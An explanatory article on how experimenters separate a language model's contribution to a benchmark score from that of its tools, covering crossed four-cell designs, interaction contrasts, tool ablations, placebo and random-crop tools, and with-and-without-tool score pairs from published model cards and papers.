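# Experimental designs for separating a model's contribution from a tool's contribution

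## What does it mean to credit a score to the model or to the tool?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot look up today's share prices or run the code it writes, and it does sums by predicting digits. Developers therefore connect models to tools, which are external programs the model can call, such as a calculator, a search engine, a code runner or a proof checker. The same model often scores higher on a test with tools, but the published score generally appears next to the model's name alone. Crediting a score to the model or to the tool means stating how much of the score, or of its rise over some earlier score, comes from each. Experimenters try to measure this by changing one part while holding the other fixed, which is difficult because the two parts often work together.

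### From a question to a score

When a model is said to "search the web" or "run code", it only writes a request, and software outside the model reads the request and runs the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". A programmer gives the model a written description of each tool, including its name, its purpose and the form its inputs must take, and the model writes its request in that form. After running the tool, the software adds the output to the conversation. The model then continues, perhaps with another request, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the run hits a limit.

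Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives a sample exchange about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes that it will check, then requests the tool get_weather with two inputs, the city and the unit (Celsius). The surrounding code has to extract the tool's name and inputs, run the lookup and send back the result. The model never receives the program that found the temperature, only the tool description it had at the start and the text that came back.

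The software that does all this is the harness, though many papers call it a scaffold. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe it as a loop that formats prompts, routes tool calls, appends the results to the conversation history and repeats until some criterion ends the run. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give an exact definition, in which a harness consists of three procedures. C builds the context, which is everything the model receives at a given step: instructions, tool descriptions and some or all of the history. U executes what the model wrote and updates the record. T determines when to stop. If *s* is the state of the run so far, one turn of the loop is

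- context = C(*s*)
- action = what the model writes, given that context
- (output, new *s*) = U(*s*, action)

and the turns continue until T ends them. A grader then converts the whole run into a score between 0 and 1.

The model is involved in one of these steps and a tool in two, because the harness has to describe the tool in C and run it in U. Switching a tool on therefore changes what the model reads before it has called anything, so the effect of having a tool can differ from the effect of the tool's output.

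A test measures the whole system, which consists of the model, the harness and the tools. The US standards agency NIST defines an agent system similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

Most benchmarks grade only the final result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For coding tasks, the grader runs the project's tests. Some graders also check the transcript, for instance to confirm that the agent called a required tool.

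A transcript cannot settle whether the model or the tool deserves credit. It may show that the model called the calculator just before giving the right answer, but not whether the model would have answered correctly without it. Crediting the calculator on that evidence resembles last-touch attribution in advertising, which assigns a whole sale to the last advertisement the customer saw. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, rejects that rule because it can give full credit to an advertisement that had no effect. Credit depends on what would have happened without the calculator, so an experiment has to run the model without it as well.

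### Four cells and a 70-point gap

The smallest experiment that varies both parts has four cells: a weaker and a stronger model, each with the tool off and on. "On" means that the harness offers the tool, whether or not the model calls it. "Off" means that the harness withholds the tool and changes as little else as possible. If no other tools remain, the agent has no tool calls to loop through, so *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), which studies systems that write mathematics in the language of the proof checker Lean, treats an agent with zero tools as a model answering in one go.

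Here is an invented example. An experimenter gives the same 100 word problems to both models, with a calculator and without.

| | Calculator off | Calculator on | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Stronger model | 40% | 90% | +50 points |
| Gain from the stronger model | +20 points | +40 points | |

The tool gain is a model's score with the tool minus its score without the tool on the same tasks. The table shows a different tool gain for each of the two models.

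The stronger model with the calculator scores 70 points higher than the weaker model without it. If we upgrade the model first, the score rises from 20 to 40, and adding the calculator then raises it to 90. This credits 20 points to the model and 50 to the tool, so the tool looks like the main cause. If we add the calculator first, the score rises from 20 to 50, and upgrading the model then raises it to 90. This credits 30 points to the tool and 40 to the model, so the model looks like the main cause. Both calculations are correct and use the same four scores, so testing on more problems would not resolve the difference.

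What separates the two accounts is the 20 points by which the calculator's gain is larger for the stronger model (50) than for the weaker one (30). This difference is the interaction. It comes straight from the four cells: the score with both improvements, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither, or

90 − 50 − 40 + 20 = 20 points.

Comparing the models gives the same figure, since the upgrade adds 40 points with the calculator and 20 without, a difference of 20. Epidemiologists do the same calculation with disease risks to find out whether two risk factors together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls the result the "interaction contrast".

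So the 70 points consist of 20 that the upgrade brings without any calculator, 30 that the calculator brings to the weaker model, and 20 that appear only when both the stronger model and the calculator are present. Removing either one eliminates those last 20 points, so, as Weitze argues for causes in general, the reason for assigning them to one is equally a reason for assigning them to the other.

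Under the simplifying assumption that neither the upgrade nor the calculator ever turns a right answer into a wrong one, the interaction is the number of problems that need both minus the number that either alone would fix. A problem needs both if the weaker model sets up the wrong equation and the stronger model sets up the right one but makes a mistake in the long division. Either alone is enough if the weaker model's only error is a multiplication that the stronger model gets right by hand. An interaction of 20 might therefore mean 20 problems that need both and none that either would fix, or it might mean 30 and 10. An interaction of zero might mean that many problems need both and equally many would be fixed by either.

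The interaction can also be negative. If the stronger model had reached only 55% with the calculator, the interaction would be 55 − 50 − 40 + 20 = −15. The model and the tool would then be partial substitutes, with the better model leaving fewer errors for the calculator to prevent.

The four scores do not show how the stronger model came to gain more. It may call the calculator on problems where the weaker model makes no call, or it may call just as often but type in the right expression more often. Weitze distinguishes these as an indirect effect, where one cause brings about the other, and an interaction, where the two causes are worth more in combination. Forcing the second cause on everyone overrides the choices that produce the indirect effect, so Weitze recommends randomizing who is eligible for it instead. A tool-on arm (an arm is one condition of an experiment) works in much the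 same way, since it makes the tool available and lets the model decide when to call it. However, this design does not separate the extra gain into the two effects.

The border between model and tool is also somewhat blurred. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use the exact formats of certain tools, such as a text editor and a command line, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Some of the benefit of such a tool therefore comes from Claude's training, and a rival model without that training doesn't get it from the same tool.

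### Points, ratios and a second meaning of "interaction"

In the example, the calculator adds more percentage points to the stronger model's score, but it multiplies the weaker model's score by 2.5 and the stronger model's by 2.25, so the weaker model benefits more on a ratio scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that, for any two exposures, whether an interaction exists and how large it is depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. Percentage points suit benchmarks because each point stands for a fixed number of solved problems, but a claim that a tool "helps stronger models more" is incomplete without its scale.

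Papers also differ in what they call the interaction. Wang and colleagues measure it as the distance between a model-harness pair's score and the score that the average effects predict. In the table, the overall mean is 50, the stronger model averages 15 points above it, and the calculator-on cells average 20 points above it. The predicted score for the stronger model with the calculator is therefore 85. The actual score is 90, so the interaction for that cell is 5. Every cell is off by 5 points, up or down, and the contrast of 20 is the sum of the four distances. An interaction of 5 in one paper and an interaction of 20 in another may therefore describe the same data.

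### Three questions that get confused

Someone who asks how much of a 90% score is "really" due to the calculator may want to know what the score would be without it. For the stronger model the answer is 40%, which anyone with access to the model can find by experiment. That answer applies only to that model, since the weaker one would fall from 50% to 20%.

Or the person may want to know what another model would score with the same calculator. That score is 50%, also found by experiment.

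Finally, the person may want to know what share of the gain each part deserves. No further run can answer this, because the example already has a score for every combination of model and tool, and both splits fit those scores. The answers to the other two questions don't settle it either. Removing the calculator lowers the best system's score by 50 points and swapping in the weaker model lowers it by 40, which gives 90 points of credit for a gain of 70. Starting from the weaker model without the calculator, upgrading the model alone adds 20 points and adding the calculator alone adds 30, which leaves 20 points of the gain unassigned.

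Dividing the credit requires a rule for splitting the joint points. Weitze sets out four requirements for a reasonable rule, one being that a cause with no effect gets no credit, and proves that a whole family of rules meets them. Under these rules, each cause receives the points it adds alone plus some fraction of the joint points. If λ is the fraction that goes to the model, from 0 to 1, then in the example the model gets 20 + 20λ points and the tool gets 50 − 20λ. Upgrading the model first corresponds to λ = 0 and adding the tool first to λ = 1, while the Shapley value, a popular rule from game theory, averages the two orders. Weitze recommends reporting the full range, which is 20 to 40 points for the model and 30 to 50 for the tool, instead of a single value. The tool gets more credit unless the model receives at least three quarters of the joint points, which the data can't rule out.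 If the model and tool don't interact, each range shrinks to a single number and the choice of λ no longer matters.

Many practical decisions don't require dividing credit into shares. A user who has the weaker model, no calculator and money for one improvement compares 40% with 50% and buys the calculator, whatever the value of λ. Weitze similarly argues that when a decision about advertising budgets is clear enough to solve directly, doing so is better than dividing up credit, and the ranges are better kept for explaining to others how the causes work.

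Published results often report one number for all three questions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, observe that people read the same agent score as a property of the model when they compare models, as a sign of the field's progress when they track a benchmark, and as a property of the whole system when they deploy it. They consider only the deployment reading well defined. That seems slightly too strict, since a comparison of models has a clear meaning once the harness and tools are identical and named. Zhang and colleagues do accept such "locked-harness" comparisons, provided the ranking is taken to hold only under that harness.

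Experimental designs differ in which cells of the table they fill. Removing the tool compares the two cells in one row. A placebo tool, which the model can call but which returns nothing useful, adds a column. So does an oracle tool, which always returns the correct output, or a degraded tool, which has deliberate faults. Running the tool without a model adds a row, as does giving the tool to people. Changing the model while keeping the tool fixed compares the cells in the "on" column. Measuring the interaction requires a crossed design, which fills the whole table by running every model under every tool set or harness.

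## What does taking the tool away show?

The most direct experiment runs one model on the same set of tasks with and without the tool, which fills one row of the four-cell table. Researchers call this an ablation, after the surgical term for removing tissue.

Before the first run, the experimenter fixes the tasks, the model and its reasoning setting, the instructions and the grader. In the tool-off arm, the experimenter also removes the tool's description and any line of the instructions that mentions the tool, because a model told about a calculator it can't use may do worse than one that isn't told about it. The grader marks answers in both arms by the same rule, and the experimenter compares the marks task by task.

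That last step matters more than it seems to. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without a tool and 60 with it. Here are two invented ways in which that could happen:

| | Tool that only repairs | Tool that repairs and breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both arms | 50 | 35 |
| Wrong without the tool, right with it (repaired) | 10 | 25 |
| Right without the tool, wrong with it (broken) | 0 | 15 |
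| Wrong in both arms | 40 | 25 |
| Score without the tool | 50 | 50 |
| Score with the tool | 60 | 60 |

The tool gain is 10 points in both columns. In the left column, a developer can leave the tool on for every task, but in the right column, a developer who could predict which tasks the tool spoils, and switch it off for those, would reach 75.

The evidence also differs in strength. If the tool made no difference, a task whose mark changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. Ten changes would then all go the same way, in either direction, about 0.2% of the time, while 40 changes would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time.

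Some marks change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Running the tool-off arm twice shows how often this happens. If 12 tasks change from fail to pass and 12 from pass to fail between two identical runs, then much of the repairing and breaking in the right-hand column is probably noise.

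### Four ways for an answer to change

The model may have solved a repaired task without calling the tool, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, split the repaired and broken tasks further by whether the model called it. They studied vision-language models, which take in both images and text, with a single tool that crops part of an image and enlarges it.

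In the right-hand column above, suppose that the model called the tool on 22 of the 25 repaired tasks and on 9 of the 15 broken ones. The tool gain then has four terms:

repaired with a call − broken with a call + repaired without a call − broken without a call = 22 − 9 + 3 − 6 = 10.

The terms in this breakdown always sum to the total by definition. It includes terms for cases where the model doesn't call the tool because the tool's description alone can change an answer, though Ma and colleagues do not present those terms as a pure effect of the description. They did remove one source of noise by having the model always choose its most probable next word.

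Each term is also a product of three fractions. Take the 22 tasks repaired with a call. The model fails 50 of the 100 tasks without the tool. Say it calls the tool on 40 of those 50 and gets 22 of the 40 right:

0.50 × 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.22.

A model that repairs 22 of its 50 failures with a tool may have called the tool on only those 22, or called it on more of them and sometimes failed. In the first case the model needs to learn to use the tool more often, and in the second it needs to learn to use it better. The tool gain alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

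A repair that includes a tool call might still be a coincidence, as last-touch attribution shows. Ma and colleagues collected 269 such repairs and asked two doctoral students and Gemini-3-Pro whether each one followed a sensible use of the tool, such as cropping the part of the image a person would have looked at. A repair passed only if the human and AI judges agreed that it did. The judges passed 93.0% of the 187 repairs by Qwen3-VL, which its maker had already trained on this tool, and 63.4% of the 82 by Qwen2.5-VL, which its maker had not. So roughly a third of Qwen2.5-VL's repairs may have had another cause.

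### What improves when a model trains with a tool

Ma and colleagues built this accounting to find out what a model learns when it trains with a tool. Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the model has a tool during this training and its score rises, it may have become better at using the tool or better at the tasks themselves.

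They trained both Qwen models with the crop tool on about 15,000 image questions, rewarding only correct final answers. They saved 21 checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training, and tested each one with and without the tool on six benchmarks that mostly require spotting small details in large images. At every checkpoint,

change in score with the tool = change in score without the tool + change in the tool gain.

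They call the first term on the right the tool-free drift and the second the tool-induced drift. If training had turned the weaker model in the calculator example into the stronger one, the tool-induced drift would be the 20 joint points. This drift is the same quantity as the interaction, and calling it "tool-induced" attributes all 20 points to the tool.

Ma and colleagues summed the absolute size of each drift over the whole of training and calculated the tool-induced share of the total, which was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Most of the drift was therefore also present with the tool switched off.

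These shares ignore whether the tool gain rose or fell, so they can't be read as the tool's portion of the credit. Qwen3-VL's tool gain shrank during training because its score without the tool rose faster than its score with it, so its share of 0.22 reflects a decline in the tool gain. Qwen2.5-VL's tool gain grew, but it started out negative. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.4% without the tool and 42.2% with it, while Qwen3-VL scored 53.0% without it and 61.2% with it.

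Splitting the growth into the four terms shows that the number of broken tasks fell steadily in both models. The fall was mostly in tasks without a tool call for Qwen2.5-VL and in tasks with one for Qwen3-VL. The number of tasks repaired with a call rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, but declined throughout in Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool without mastering it.

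A model's repair rate can stall over time even if the model is getting better with the tool. As it improves, it fails fewer tasks without the tool, and the failures that remain are the hard ones. In the study's check for this effect, the repair rate rose substantially on the tasks that each model had failed at the start, but barely moved on the tasks that it still could not solve without the tool.

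The researchers examined 370 tasks that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training, and still failed with the tool available. In 271 of them, the model never called the tool. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 of these and judged that the model should have called it in 82. In the other 99 tasks, the model cropped the wrong place 52 times, and 37 times it cropped the right place but still answered wrongly. In the remaining 10, the detail was still too small or unclear after zooming. A low tool gain can therefore mean that the model doesn't call a useful tool, and removing the tool can't distinguish this from a tool that is little help.

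The study covers one tool and two fairly small models, as its authors acknowledge. It also seems that a model could partly replace zooming by learning to see better, but could do much less to replace looking up yesterday's news.

### Extra attempts can look like a tool gain

When a tool can check work, the tool gain also includes the value of extra attempts. A model with a code runner or a proof checker can try something, see it fail and try again, whereas a model without one usually gets a single attempt. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, even if it learns nothing from the failures.

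The remedy is a tool-off arm that also gets several attempts. This is easy to arrange in Lean, where the proof checker accepts or rejects a proof outright, so an experimenter can draw eight proofs from the model and count the task as solved if any of them passes. Ammanamanchi, in *What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?*, did this on a frozen set of 100 tasks:

- One attempt, with no feedback, solved 0 tasks.
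- The best of eight independent attempts solved 3.
- An agent with a budget of eight that received the compiler's error messages solved 5 to 8, across four runs with Gemini models.

Compiler feedback appears to add 5 to 8 solved tasks compared with the single attempt, but 2 to 5 compared with the best of eight attempts. The second comparison is the fairer estimate of what the compiler messages themselves contributed. All four runs beat the control, which is encouraging, but they differ from one another by as much as 3 tasks, so I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gain.

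Ammanamanchi also added richer tools, including library search and retrieval of relevant theorems. These did not reliably improve the prover. They changed what the agent looked up and cited and which tasks it solved, but the total number solved could stay similar. In many unsuccessful runs, the agent kept probing and never turned the evidence it had into a finished proof.

The choice of control made a similar difference in *Certifying Failed Lean Proof-Agent Searches with Exact Replay*, although the help was information in the prompt. A proof-search agent solved 10 of 100 gaps in a Lean project. For 74 of the failures, the researchers certified that repeating the same search steps would never work. Adding the statements of available lemmas (smaller results already proved) to the prompt repaired 16 of the 74. Widening the search by a matched amount, with no new information, repaired 6. Another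 control used the statement to be proved but ignored where the search had got stuck, and it repaired 12. Knowing where the search got stuck therefore gave an advantage of 4 repairs, too few to rule out chance.

### When other tools can do the same job

Coding agents usually have several tools, so an agent that loses one may just use another. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with three sets of tools. The first was each agent's normal set, which included separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The second kept the command line (bash) and tools for browsing files but removed the editing tools. The third had only execute_code, which runs Python and bash. The tasks were 100 repairs to real software from the benchmark SWE-bench and a set of self-contained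 computation problems.

Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between the arms for every combination of agent and task type, and none of the headline differences was statistically significant. With execute_code alone, Claude Code cost 24.6% less on the computation problems than in its cheapest other arm, and Codex cost 19.9% less on the software repairs. Claude Code cost 14.4% more on the repairs, though that difference could be noise.

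An ablation measures how much a tool adds over the best substitute the agent still has. An agent with bash can read, search and write files by typing commands, so most of the removed tools duplicated abilities the agent kept. The result therefore doesn't show that editing tools are worthless. It also doesn't show what code execution is worth, because all three arms could run code.

That distance also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues recount that the developers of the coding agent SWE-agent once gained 10.7 points on SWE-bench by giving the model a purpose-built interface instead of a plain command line. Later, mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines with only bash, scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark. Later models seem to need the special interface less, so an ablation result goes out of date along with the model it was run on.

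Yang and colleagues also had to make sure that the agent didn't use the tool when it was supposed to be off. Codex has no switch for its built-in file-patching tool, so they told the agent in the prompt not to use it and then counted violations in the logs, which came to less than 1% of calls. Without that count, a tie between the arms could mean that the agent had ignored the restriction.

When tools complement each other, removing them one at a time exaggerates their value. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, which are mathematical formulas that establish a property of a system. Lean and an SMT solver (a program that searches for counterexamples to logical and arithmetical claims) check the certificates and return feedback. The complete system solved 81 of 105 problems, compared with 57 without Lean and 60 without the solver.

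In these ablations, removing Lean lost 24 problems and removing the solver lost 21, a total of 45. Yet a version that made one proposal and received no feedback still solved 63, only 18 fewer than the complete system. A problem that needs both checkers is lost when either is removed, so the two ablations count it twice. Separate ablations of several tools should therefore never be added up. The one-proposal version isn't a true no-tools arm, since something still has to verify the proposal.

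### The pairs that laboratories publish

AI companies now publish some scores in pairs, with and without tools. The fullest recent set is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The table shows Fable 5.1's scores, except on ArXivMath, where Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1.

| Benchmark | Task | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
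|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in dozens of subjects | 60.9% | 65.0% | +4.1 |
| ArXivMath | Research-level mathematics | 91.33% | 93.88% | +2.55 |
| Chartography | Reading unusual kinds of chart | 42.6% | 86.2% | +43.6 |
| BenchCAD | Writing code that rebuilds a 3D part from pictures (overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.843 | +0.406 |
| GDP.pdf | Professional questions about documents | 85.4% | 85.1% | −0.3 |

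The pairs are useful because one laboratory ran both arms with the same model at its highest effort setting and averaged several runs. Fable 5.1's gain from tools depends on the task. Tools double its score on charts but leave its average on documents unchanged. Some benchmarks also leave little room for improvement. On ArXivMath, Mythos 5.1 answered 49 problems four times each and got only 17 of the 196 answers wrong without tools, so its gain of 2.55 points with tools amounts to 5 more correct answers.

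The paired scores don't show which tool produced a gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model "with tools" could search the web, fetch web pages, run code and call tools from within code. The gain of 4.1 points might come entirely from search, or from search and code on questions that needed both. The two averages also don't show how many tasks the tools helped with and how many they made worse. The change of −0.3 on GDP.pdf could mean that the model ignored its tools, or that it gained on some documents and lost about as much on others.

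The arms also differ in more than the tools. On GDP.pdf, the no-tools arm received each document inside the prompt, and Anthropic truncated any that exceeded a size limit. The tools arm received the file in a container, a small isolated computer where the model could open it with software. On Humanity's Last Exam, only the tools arm could find leaked answers online, so Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from such a source. Both decisions are sensible, but they change the input or the marking as well as the tools.

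Anthropic reports that BenchCAD scores rise substantially with computing time, especially when tools let the model check its intermediate results visually. As with compiler feedback in Lean, some of the gain probably comes from redrawing the part after seeing what went wrong. A no-tools arm with several attempts would be less conclusive here, because the model would have to choose between its drafts without being able to render them.

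Comparing pairs from different releases is tempting. Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model, scored 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 57.9% with them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*. With the figures in the system card, that gives this sequence:

- Opus 4.8: 8.1 points
- Opus 5: 7.0 points
- Fable 5: 6.0 points
- Fable 5.1: 4.1 points

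The higher a model scores without tools, the less it gains from them. Better models may know more of what earlier models had to look up, which would make model and tool partial substitutes. But the rules for the tools arm may have changed between releases, and I can't rule out that stricter blocking of websites caused some of the decline in gains.

Sources often report a score only with tools or only without them. The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists Humanity's Last Exam with tools (74.2%) and Chartography without them (73.4%), so the tool gain can't be calculated from the table for either benchmark. Taking the missing score from another document is risky because reported scores can differ. The same table gives Fable 5.1 a no-tools score of 44.8% on Chartography, while the system card gives 42.6%. Still, since no score can exceed 100%, tools can add at most 26.6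 points to Fable 5.2 on Chartography, well below the 43.6 points they added to Fable 5.1.

Public rankings can be even vaguer. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* ranks 16 models by their scores on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but it lists the harness for the top model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, as "Not recorded". Readers therefore can't tell what to remove to measure the tool gain.

### Models that trained with the tool

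The most serious objection to removing a tool is that the model may have learned to rely on it during training. Suppose a developer trains a model with a search engine always available. The model can earn its rewards by looking facts up, so training puts little pressure on it to memorize them. It may also acquire habits that make no sense without the tool, such as planning a search as the first step of every answer. When the search engine is removed, the model does worse than an otherwise identical model trained without one.

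Suppose a model scores 70% with search and 40% without it, while a twin trained without search scores 55%, also without it. The ablation gives a tool gain of 30 points, but a developer who had trained the twin instead of building the search engine would have lost only 15 points. The tool-off score is accurate for the first model but understates how well a model trained without search would do.

Ma and colleagues tested this directly by training a twin of each model with the same reinforcement learning procedure but no crop tool. They then compared the twins with the original models, testing all of them without the tool. The Qwen2.5-VL twin finished at 64.4%, and the model trained with the tool finished at 63.6%. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%. Over all 21 checkpoints, the average gap between twin and original was 1.75 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.91 for Qwen3-VL. Training with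 the tool had not made either model noticeably worse without it.

This is good evidence against the objection, but only for the case tested. The training was short, and Qwen3-VL's maker had already trained it on cropping before the experiment began, so its twin was not new to the tool. A crop tool also supplies no facts, so a model can't rely on it instead of learning them. I would guess that the handicap is larger with a search engine or a calculator, which can take over whole kinds of work. Training a twin for each of the largest models would be extremely expensive, so the published pairs for those models have no comparable check.

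Whether the handicap matters depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know what happens when its search service goes down needs the score of the model it actually uses, handicap included, and not the twin's. Someone who wants to know how much of a decade's progress came from better models and how much from better tools needs the twin's score, or should at least acknowledge that the tool-off score is a low estimate of the model's contribution.

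Training can distort the tool-on arm just as badly. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained heavily on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* reports that Goedel-Prover-V2's base model produced valid tool calls 89.4% of the time, while the prover produced almost none, even when explicitly told to use tools. An ablation on the prover would show a gain of about zero for any tool. After further training on a small amount of data showing an agent at work in Lean, the prover recovered its general ability to use tools.

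## How can the cost of using a tool be separated from the value of its output?

Giving a model a calculator changes the format of the prompt, the routine the model follows to make a call, and the information it receives. If the prompt and the routine together lower the model's score by 10 points and the calculator's output raises it by 12, an ablation shows a net gain of only 2. The developer may then discard a good calculator when the problem is the prompt.

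### Adding the pieces one at a time

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, introduced the three changes in sequence. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 500 grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K. Each problem came in five versions: the original, and four padded with sentences that sound relevant but do not help, such as remarks about another person's sales. Every model faced every version under four conditions:

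- **Plain reasoning (A).** The model works through the problem in writing, with no tool.
- **Formatted prompt (B).** The prompt takes the layout used for tool calls, but there is no tool to call.
- **Placebo tool (C).** The model calls the calculator as usual, but the harness returns a stub with no result in it.
- **Real tool (D).** The calculator works.

If the letters stand for the scores, then B − A is the cost of the format, C − B the cost of the calling routine, and D − C the value of the tool's output. They add up to the ordinary tool gain:

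(B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C) = D − A.

The three differences add up to the correct total whatever the two middle conditions, B and C, measured, because B and C cancel. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the differences are labeled correctly.

Qwen3-4B scored 85.44%, 84.84%, 30.64% and 52.08%, which gives

- format: 84.84 − 85.44 = −0.60
- calling routine: 30.64 − 84.84 = −54.20
- tool output: 52.08 − 30.64 = +21.44
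- total: 52.08 − 85.44 = −33.36.

By this calculation, the calculator's answers added 21 points, and the routine for obtaining them subtracted 54. Zhang and colleagues call such losses the "tool-use tax". They ran the same chain on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, with tools for searching and reading sentences, comparing values and calculating.

| Task | Model | Format | Calling routine | Tool output | Total |
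|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| Word problems | Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| Word problems | GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

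All six totals are negative, but those on HotpotQA are small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one wrong step ruins a multi-step calculation, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or memory.

Distracting text in the input did not cause the drop in scores with the calculator, although the paper presents the drop as a weakness that appears when the input contains such text. On the original word problems, without any padding, using the calculator lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 39.8 points, compared with an average of 31.8 on the padded versions. The other two models also lost more on the originals.

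### Gains that plain reasoning already had

On the word problems, every model scored over 20 points higher with the calculator's real output than with the placebo, yet every model did better still with plain reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a measure they call capability overlap. They take the problems that a model solved with the real tool but not with the placebo, and calculate the share that the same model also solved by plain reasoning. Qwen3-4B had 673 such cases among the 2,500 problem versions and solved 603 of them by plain reasoning, an overlap of 89.6%. The calculator seems to have supplied something the model lacked only in the other 70. The overlap was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

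These percentages mostly reflect how easy the problems were. If the calculator had helped on problems picked at random, the overlap would equal the plain-reasoning score, which was 85.4%, 91.4% and 90.7% for the three models. The measured figures are only 3 to 5 points higher. The HotpotQA result is more informative. GPT-4.1-mini answered 87.1% of those questions by plain reasoning, but its overlap was 56.1%, so the tools helped disproportionately with questions it could not answer alone. That overlap is based on just 57 cases.

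In general, a tool still seems to add most where the model is weakest. *TIDE-Bench* (2026), which compares scores with and without tools across several kinds of task, reports weak or negative gains in mathematics and the largest gain on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

The 603 overlap cases are problems that Qwen3-4B solved alone, failed when the calculator returned nothing (the placebo), and solved again when the calculator worked. Part of the tool's apparent benefit therefore comes from reversing failures that the placebo caused.

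### How a placebo does harm of its own

The prompt for the tool conditions instructs the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head". In the placebo condition, a model that obeys does no arithmetic itself and gets no results from the calculator, a loss that doesn't occur when the calculator works. The drop of 54.20 points therefore combines the harm from making calls with the harm from receiving empty replies.

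If the empty reply accounts for 20 of those points, the routine lowers the score by 34.20 points instead of 54.20, and the output raises it by 1.44 instead of 21.44. The total is still −33.36, so the four scores are compatible with either reading.

The two prompts also differ in a way that has little to do with calculators. The plain prompt makes the model write out its working before it answers, while the tool prompt tells it to answer first and explain briefly afterwards. Some of the tax may therefore come from answering without written working.

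The models also stopped too soon. With the real calculator they made between 1.05 and 1.45 calls per problem on average, although many of the problems need several operations. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small classifier to decide, whenever the model was about to answer, whether it should make another call first. On problems held out from training, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 69.12%, and to 74.88% when the model also had to reason in words before calling again. Qwen3-32B improved much less, from 73.28% to 77.04%. Because changing the prompt and stopping rule recovered so much of the lost accuracy, the loss must come at least partly from the harness and can't be a fixed effect of tool use.

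Clearer evidence of placebo harm comes from models that crop and enlarge parts of an image. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every crop that a model requested with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the image. These are three of their six models on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures:

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Runs that hit the call limit with random crops |
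|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Reading the last row as a staged chain doesn't give a sensible cost for calling the tool. It would give Mini-o3 a routine cost of 58.7 points and an output value of 64.2, yet Mini-o3 does better with the tool than without it. In the transcripts, the models often recognised that the crop did not match the request, asked again, and frequently ran out of calls. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the call limit, accuracy partly recovered, so the missing answers explain only some of the fall.

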